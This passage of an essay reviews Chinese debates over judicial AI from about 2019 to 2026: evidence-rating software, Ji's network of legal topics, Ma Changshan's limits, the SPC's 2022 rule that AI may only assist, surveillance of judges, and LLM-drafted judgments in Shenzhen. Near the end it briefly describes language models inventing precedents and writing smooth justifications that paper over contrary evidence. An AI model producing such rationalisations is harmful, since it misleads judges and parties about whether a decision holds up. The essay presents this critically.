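*Problems and Responses* proposed a compromise in which the software first rates each piece of evidence, and the judge then reviews the ratings, corrects them and notes the reasons. The software continues with the corrected ratings, and its developers learn from the notes. In the trial run of the 206 system, a case contained more than 300 pieces of evidence on average, so a proper review would take many hours. Judges would also see the software's rating before forming their own view, which would make it harder to weigh the evidence freely. They could instead record their own view before seeing the rating.

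Li Siyuan (2022), in *Hidden Worries over the Defendant's Right to Challenge Evidence in the Age of AI*, argues that a "new statutory evidence" doctrine narrows defendants' rights, and that defendants should be able to challenge the data as well as the evidence. The defence can cross-examine a witness, but it can do little to challenge a software rating if nobody will explain how the software produced it.

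### Arguments as a network

In *Legal Argumentation in the Age of AI* (2019), Ji gives a theoretical account of this worry and tries to resolve it. He distinguishes legal interpretation from legal argumentation. Interpretation means deriving the answer from a rule and a set of facts, on the assumption that an answer exists. In argumentation, the parties exchange reasons, and a conclusion is justified when nobody has any objections left. Only disputed claims need arguing, and anyone who disputes a claim must give a reason.

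Ji argues that software is better suited to interpretation than to legal argument, so courts that adopt it to keep personal preference out of legal argument may lose the argument as well. He adds that preference still enters through choices inside the algorithm. Because nobody can inspect those choices, he says, the supposedly objective system becomes as arbitrary as the worst judge.

He thought two old problems in AI were obstacles to building a program that could argue. The frame problem is that a program without common sense cannot tell what is relevant in an open situation. If a buyer wants to return a flat after learning that somebody was murdered there, people see at once that the murder might matter and the murderer's shoe size does not, but a program with rules about damp and cracked walls cannot tell which fact to ignore. The symbol-grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist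 Stevan Harnad described in 1990, is that a program connects words only to other words, not to the things they stand for.

Ji believed that only an enormous database of common sense could help, and that building it might never end. But language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text without anyone building such a database, and they handle the example of the murder flat easily. Philosophers still dispute whether the models' words are grounded in anything.

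His own proposal begins with a list of 64 topics, or standard considerations that lawyers raise in argument, which the German jurist Gerhard Struck collected in 1971. They include "doubt benefits the accused", "no one may be a judge in their own case" and the advice to draw lots where something cannot be divided. Ji found the list untidy but useful. He also wanted lawyers to write down the meta-rules that software lacked. For example, the law should hold people to an earlier statement that someone else relied on if the harm to the other person would otherwise exceed the harm to them, and the case for this gets stronger the longer the statement has stood. This rule is precise enough to program, except for the comparison of harms, which someone still has to make.

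Ji then weights the topics by the links between them. His example has six topics, A to F. C is linked to A, B, D and E, while D and E are also linked to each other and to F. The simplest score is a topic's number of links. In a method by the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, a link to a well-connected topic counts for more. Each topic's new score is the sum of its neighbours' scores. D's neighbours are C, E and F, which have 4, 3 and 2 links, so D gets 9. This step is repeated until the proportions between the scores stop changing, and then each score is divided by the highest.

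| Topic | Links | After one round | Final score in Ji's table | Final score, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F | 2 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Ji's score of 0.89 for C is wrong. It should be 1.00, which ties C exactly with D and E. Once the proportions have settled, each round multiplies every score by the same number, x. If C, D and E each score 1, then A and B, whose only neighbour is C, must score 1/x, and F, whose neighbours are D and E, must score 2/x. For each of C, D and E, the neighbours' scores add up to 2 + 2/x. This sum must equal x, so x is about 2.73, A and B score 0.37, and F scores 0.73. The printed 0.89 is 8 divided by 9, C's score after a single round, which seems to have been included among the final values by mistake.

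The slip changes the ranking, since Ji puts C third, behind D and E. C still loses the lead it had on a simple count, because two of its four links go to topics with no other connections.

The larger problem is that a well-connected consideration does not necessarily carry much weight in law. Suppose A is the rule that no one may judge their own case. It may come up only once, linked to one other topic, and score 0.37, but if the judge is the plaintiff's brother, it decides the matter regardless of D and E. A vague topic such as "interest" or "appropriateness", both of which are on Struck's list, has links to nearly everything but settles very little. The links in Ji's network also have no direction or sign, so a topic gains as much from an argument that refutes it as from one that supports it. And a lawyer who knew how the scoring worked could raise a favourite topic's score by mentioning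 it alongside as many others as possible.

Ji cites a study that applied similar mathematics to 26,681 American judgments from 1791 to 2005, with citations as the links. This use is better grounded, because a judge who cites a precedent has used it as a reason, and the researchers compared their ranking with other measures of importance. Ji would also count how often principles appear in judgments, in the press and in online debate. A court that weighted principles by their popularity online could be influenced by any campaign, although public anger did help Zhao Chunhua. Counting appearances in past judgments brings back the problem Ji had raised a year earlier, because old habits would again become the standard.

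The network is more convincing as a way to track an argument than as a way to decide it. Ji also sketches this use, with a protocol in which each side can make a claim, concede, deny, cite a rule, rebut or withdraw. A program that followed the protocol could show the judge which objection nobody had answered and let the judge decide how much weight to give it. This would give the parties a reason to keep arguing, because an unanswered point would stay on the judge's screen until somebody dealt with it. Li Ting's *Judicial Justice in the Age of AI* (2023) also proposed building legal argumentation into judicial AI.

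## The rule that AI may only assist, and language models in court, 2020 to 2026

Ji distinguished software that helps a judge search from software that writes the judgment, while Ma Changshan, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, distinguished easy cases from hard ones. In *The Reshaping Effect of Judicial AI and Its Limits* (2020), Ma argued that algorithms can serve formal justice, the application of the same rules in the same way to everyone, but that in complex cases they can rarely achieve substantive justice, a result that is right for the people involved.

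### Ma Changshan's middle position

A judge's sentence reflects the judge's mood, energy and prejudices as well as the crime. Ma expected these individual errors to cancel out across the 300,000 cases behind the 206 system's theft model, leaving the judges' combined wisdom. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that everyone shares, but Ma thought shared prejudice less likely among trained judges deciding real cases than among voters. However, shared training can also produce shared mistakes. If most judges hesitate to suspend the sentence of a migrant worker with no fixed address in the city, averaging their decisions will preserve that hesitation.

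Ma's account of how Shanghai built its software gives more reasons for doubt. The checklists for murder came mainly from 591 cases that the city's courts had closed between 2012 and 2016. The software for civil and administrative cases started with eight of 528 types of dispute. Its developers had labelled about 5,800 case files, while Shanghai's courts received 51,312 new disputes over traffic accidents alone in 2016. People had to choose the years, the types of dispute and the labels. Ma thought two teams of programmers working separately from the same data might well produce programs that gave different answers.

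Ma knew that judges' minds are black boxes too, but he argued that a judge's mistakes stay local and other people can correct them, whereas an algorithm repeats its mistake in every court and the people it affects can't question it. That is a fair point about scale, but a mistake that software makes everywhere is also easier to find and only needs fixing once, provided that somebody outside the court is allowed to look for it.

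One of Ma's hard cases is Liao Dan, who forged a hospital's payment stamp to get treatment for his wife's kidney failure. Over four years he cheated the hospital of more than 170,000 yuan. In December 2012 a Beijing court sentenced him to three years in prison for fraud but suspended the sentence. A program can look up the penalty for that sum, but Ma doubted that it could weigh the sum against the wife's life, because people have never agreed on how to rank the values involved. Language models can now set out both sides of such a case fluently, which weakens Ma's doubt about their ability. It doesn't settle who is entitled to do the weighing, and Ma wanted a person to make the final decision however good the software became.

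Ma also asked what would happen to appeals. If all four levels of court used the same program, the appeal court would get the same answer as the trial court, and the appeal would be pointless. If each level had its own, the courts would have to justify giving district courts a worse one. The same problem of unequal software arises between rich and poor provinces. This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't depend on the software being bad.

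In December 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court had already given judgment in a dispute over a smart contract (a contract that software carries out automatically), which became known as China's first case "without human intervention". The Beijing Internet Court sent legal notices that locked the recipient's phone until the recipient had read them. The lock could also stop people from paying for things or talking to their families, so a small piece of code had given the court a new power without any change in the law. Ma noticed that courts and engineers wrote such code with little involvement from lawyers, scholars or the public. He wanted outsiders to help design the systems, the results to be explainable, and people harmed by the results to have a remedy.

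### The Opinions of December 2022

The SPC made AI's assisting role official on 8 December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 5 of its Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields sets out the assistance principle. AI may not replace the judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference for trying or supervising cases. Judicial personnel must always make the decision, and whoever makes it bears the responsibility.

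The words about the level of technology mean that the rule does not depend on AI being incompetent. Wu Xuyang had left open the possibility that a better method would one day match human lawyers, but the rule in the Opinions would still apply if it did. Ji's objections did not depend on weak technology either. The English version of Ji's article opens by declaring that the "singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence, is imminent.

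The rest of the document is much less cautious. Its targets were a fairly complete system of judicial AI by 2025 and high-level support at every stage of a case by 2030. Courts are to develop software that reviews evidence, supports decisions in every type of case, and drafts and checks documents, so "assistance" covers nearly everything a judge does before signing.

Article 5 also lets users decline the tools or stop using them at any time. This seems to answer the fear that software would bind judges, but the right probably covers only software that assists judges, not software that monitors them. Article 10 tells courts to develop warnings for judgments that deviate from the usual pattern, and the division chief is the natural user of such warnings. A judge in a burglary case could close the sentencing tool, work out the sentence unaided and still trigger a warning. Cui had wanted one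 system to both assist and monitor judges, and the Opinions keep both functions.

Several scholars had asked for rules of this kind, and the Opinions meet some of their demands better than others.

| Earlier demand | What the Opinions provide |
|---|---|
| A human judge makes the final decision (*Problems and Responses*, Ma) | Article 5 requires this |
| The court can recover its losses from a developer at fault (*Problems and Responses*) | No clause on recovery |
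| A statute defines the duties of engineers and data departments (Ji) | A general duty to develop and run products lawfully, in a policy document |
| Lawyers, scholars and the public help design the software (Ma) | Article 16 brings in companies, universities and research institutes |
| People whom the software harms have a remedy (Ma) | No procedure for them |

The overlap does not prove that the SPC took the idea from the scholars. Ma observed in 2020 that most countries already gave algorithms only a supporting role, so the court could have found it in many places.

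The rule includes no test for whether AI has only assisted. Suppose a judge opens a long AI-written draft, reads the last page and signs. A human has made the decision and will answer for it, so the judge has kept to the letter of Article 5. The Opinions set no minimum level of checking and don't require the court to keep the draft, which would at least show what the judge changed. Article 7 calls for ways to investigate responsibility but sets no penalty, and the ethics committees in Article 20 deal with the risks of systems, not with individual judgments. The Opinions also give no new ground of appeal to a defendant who suspects that nobody read the draft.

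According to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, China has no law specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, and training in its use is neither mandatory nor systematic.

Zheng Xi (2025), in *Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI*, argues that technology companies build and maintain the systems and also act, in substance, as data processors, controllers of the procedure and participants in judging. This is close to Ji's argument about shared responsibility, and it came three years after the SPC had assigned all responsibility to the decision-maker. Zheng Xi proposes "limited participation", with a clear boundary between public and private tasks, technical standards, duties to protect data, and supervision of the companies.

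### Transparent to whom

Article 6 requires transparency, which sounds like what Ma wanted, but it leaves the examination to "relevant responsible" bodies. They must be able to examine how a system collects data and interprets legal language, and the logic behind its proposals. Courts must explain in plain terms what a product can and can't do, but nothing obliges a judge to tell the parties that AI was used in their case.

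Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, think this reflects a different meaning of transparency more than an oversight. They compared Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia. In the common-law countries, transparency lets the parties contest what the software did, while in China it lets supervising authorities follow the process.

They find a similar split over "reliability". Common-law courts ask whether the output is accurate in the case at hand, and rely on the opposing party to challenge it and on penalties afterwards. Chinese courts focus on the reliability of the system as a whole, under central oversight. An SPC plan for 2021 to 2025 fits this description because it set a target of at least 90 per cent accuracy for software that assists judges. That may be a respectable average, but it does not help a defendant whose case is among the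 other 10 per cent unless someone notices the error, and the defendant has the most reason to look for it.

Fan Chuanming compares a judge whose work is transparent to superiors to a prisoner in the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Guards in its central tower can look into every cell, but the prisoners never know whether anyone is watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault saw it as an example of power that works by making people check themselves. In a digital court, a superior can open the judge's case at any moment, and the judge can't tell whether one has. Some systems intervene only when the judge departs from a preset standard. The intermediate court of Taizhou, a city in Zhejiang, had a system with 60 risk indicators and warnings in red, yellow and blue.

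Assessments affect a judge's grade, bonus and place in the quota of judges, and the data for them come increasingly from the same systems. A judge who cares about these things therefore has reason to use as little discretion as possible, even if nobody makes a threat. Fan contrasts the resulting uniformity with the coherence that the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked of judges. Dworkin's judge follows the principles behind earlier decisions, and may have to depart from the usual outcome to do so. A judge who copies the usual outcome to avoid a yellow warning looks consistent but has stopped interpreting the law. Fan concludes that the system strengthens judges' responsibility on paper but weakens it in practice.

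Ma had also used the image of the panopticon four years earlier, but thought digital courts reversed it by making everyone visible to everyone else. In an online hearing, everyone appears in a window of the same size, the raised bench is gone, and the parties can see the evidence as well as the judge can. Fan agrees that judges have lost their raised position before the parties, but writes about judges' relationship with their superiors, who do not appear on the screen.

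Fan's evidence comes mostly from policy documents and descriptions of software, so it shows what superiors can do but not how judges have reacted. Some of the same documents also require court leaders to leave a record in the system when they intervene in a case. If courts enforce that, judges would have some protection against the private, unrecorded pressure that leaders could apply before. Lim and Akdemir write that Chinese judges welcome AI as a way to standardise the law, whereas common-law judges see it as a threat to their authority. That may be truer of the courts as an institution than of a judge whose draft the software has just flagged yellow.

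### Language models write the reasons

In his 2021 essay *Will the Era of AI Judges Come?*, Zuo found that Chinese judicial AI was still "weak", with no part in the important steps of a decision and no real effect on sentencing. This slightly overstated the case, since Hainan's sentencing system had helped produce judgments in 2017. Zuo still blamed developers for preferring maps of legal concepts to statistics. He wrote that the result would be a "trained" AI judge without practical reason.

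Within three years, courts were using large language models. The basic court of Xiangzhou, a district of Zhuhai in Guangdong province, put its own model into service on 29 September 2024. Zheng Xi calls it the first that a basic court had developed and trained. Caixin (2025) reports that the SPC launched a legal language model named Faxin in late 2024. The best-documented case is Shenzhen, also in Guangdong.

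These models have made several premises of the earlier debate outdated. Developers no longer need to map every legal concept by hand before a program can use it. A current model would have little trouble with Shuai's example of the suspect who ran to the police station after a scolding from an older sister. Ji thought software was suited to deriving answers from rules but poorly suited to argument, and Ma thought it reduced disputes to yes or no. A language model, however, can argue either side at any length. Zuo's objections to the data still hold for any model that learns from published judgments. Language models can also invent statutes or precedents, which the old rule-based programs could not.

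Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Shenzhen court that systematically used a model to generate judicial opinions, arguably the first court in the world to do so. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes the reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text into the final judgment. Liu and Li consider this pattern typical and expect it to last.

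Ji had feared that the judge would wait for the draft and then sign it. In the Shenzhen pattern, the judge decides the result before seeing any draft, so a human still makes the decision, which fits Article 5 well. But a case study of a single court can't show how often judges elsewhere skip the first step, or how carefully they carry out the last one.

The pattern also has a drawback that neither Ji nor Zuo described. Writing out the reasons for a decision tests it. For example, a judge who believes a landlord's claim that the tenant never paid has to account for a bank receipt that suggests otherwise when drafting the judgment. The judge may find that the explanation doesn't work and change the result. A model instructed to justify a ruling for the landlord will produce some explanation of the receipt, and it will probably read well, so the judge never confronts the problem.

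Zuo had complained that a court's written reasons might not be its real ones. When a model writes the reasons after the decision, that gap between written and real reasons becomes a routine part of the procedure. Later models trained on these judgments will learn from reasons an earlier model wrote.

How much this matters depends on how thoroughly the judge revises the draft, and therefore on how long the judge spends on it. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that Shenzhen's system is used in filing, document review, hearings and drafting, and that it cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. That is far too short if it includes the judge's reading, but the figure may cover only the machine's work, in which case it doesn't measure how long the judge spends on the text afterwards.

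William Zheng (2026), a reporter for the South China Morning Post, cites the court's own figures showing that each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the Guangdong average. With about 250 working days in a year, a judge had about three cases a day and less than three hours for each, including reading the file, holding any hearing, deciding the case and checking the draft. Many were probably routine debt claims that need far less time, and judges have assistants. Still, a judge with this workload has a strong reason to trust a draft that looks right.

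The court says AI contributed to the 50 per cent rise, but the totals don't show how much. More filings, a larger share of simple cases or longer hours would also raise the number of cases per judge. A better test would compare similar cases with and without the system and count successful appeals as well as finished cases.

### Policy in 2026

On 9 March 2026 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that work on AI-assisted trial systems must proceed steadily and prudently. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), Zhang repeated that AI may only assist and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The Opinions of 2022 had assigned that responsibility to "the decision-maker", so naming judges makes it a little clearer that software companies cannot share it. Still, the Shenzhen court announced in 2026 that dozens more cities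 would introduce its software.

The SPC issued another set of Opinions on 7 September 2026, but these deal mainly with AI as the subject of lawsuits. Zhao, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, describes them as a national benchmark for who is liable when AI causes harm. Lv (2026) reports in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* that they concentrate on matters such as deepfakes, algorithmic price discrimination and self-driving car accidents.

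In 2025 a lower court, the Xiamen Maritime Court, had already ruled on a lawyer's use of AI in a civil case. It required lawyers to disclose such use fully, including in writing briefs, and then issued trial guidelines for everyone taking part in litigation. The 2022 Opinions don't require judges to tell lawyers when AI wrote the reasons for a judgment. A lawyer preparing an appeal might want to know, because reasons that a model wrote to fit a decision need to be read differently.
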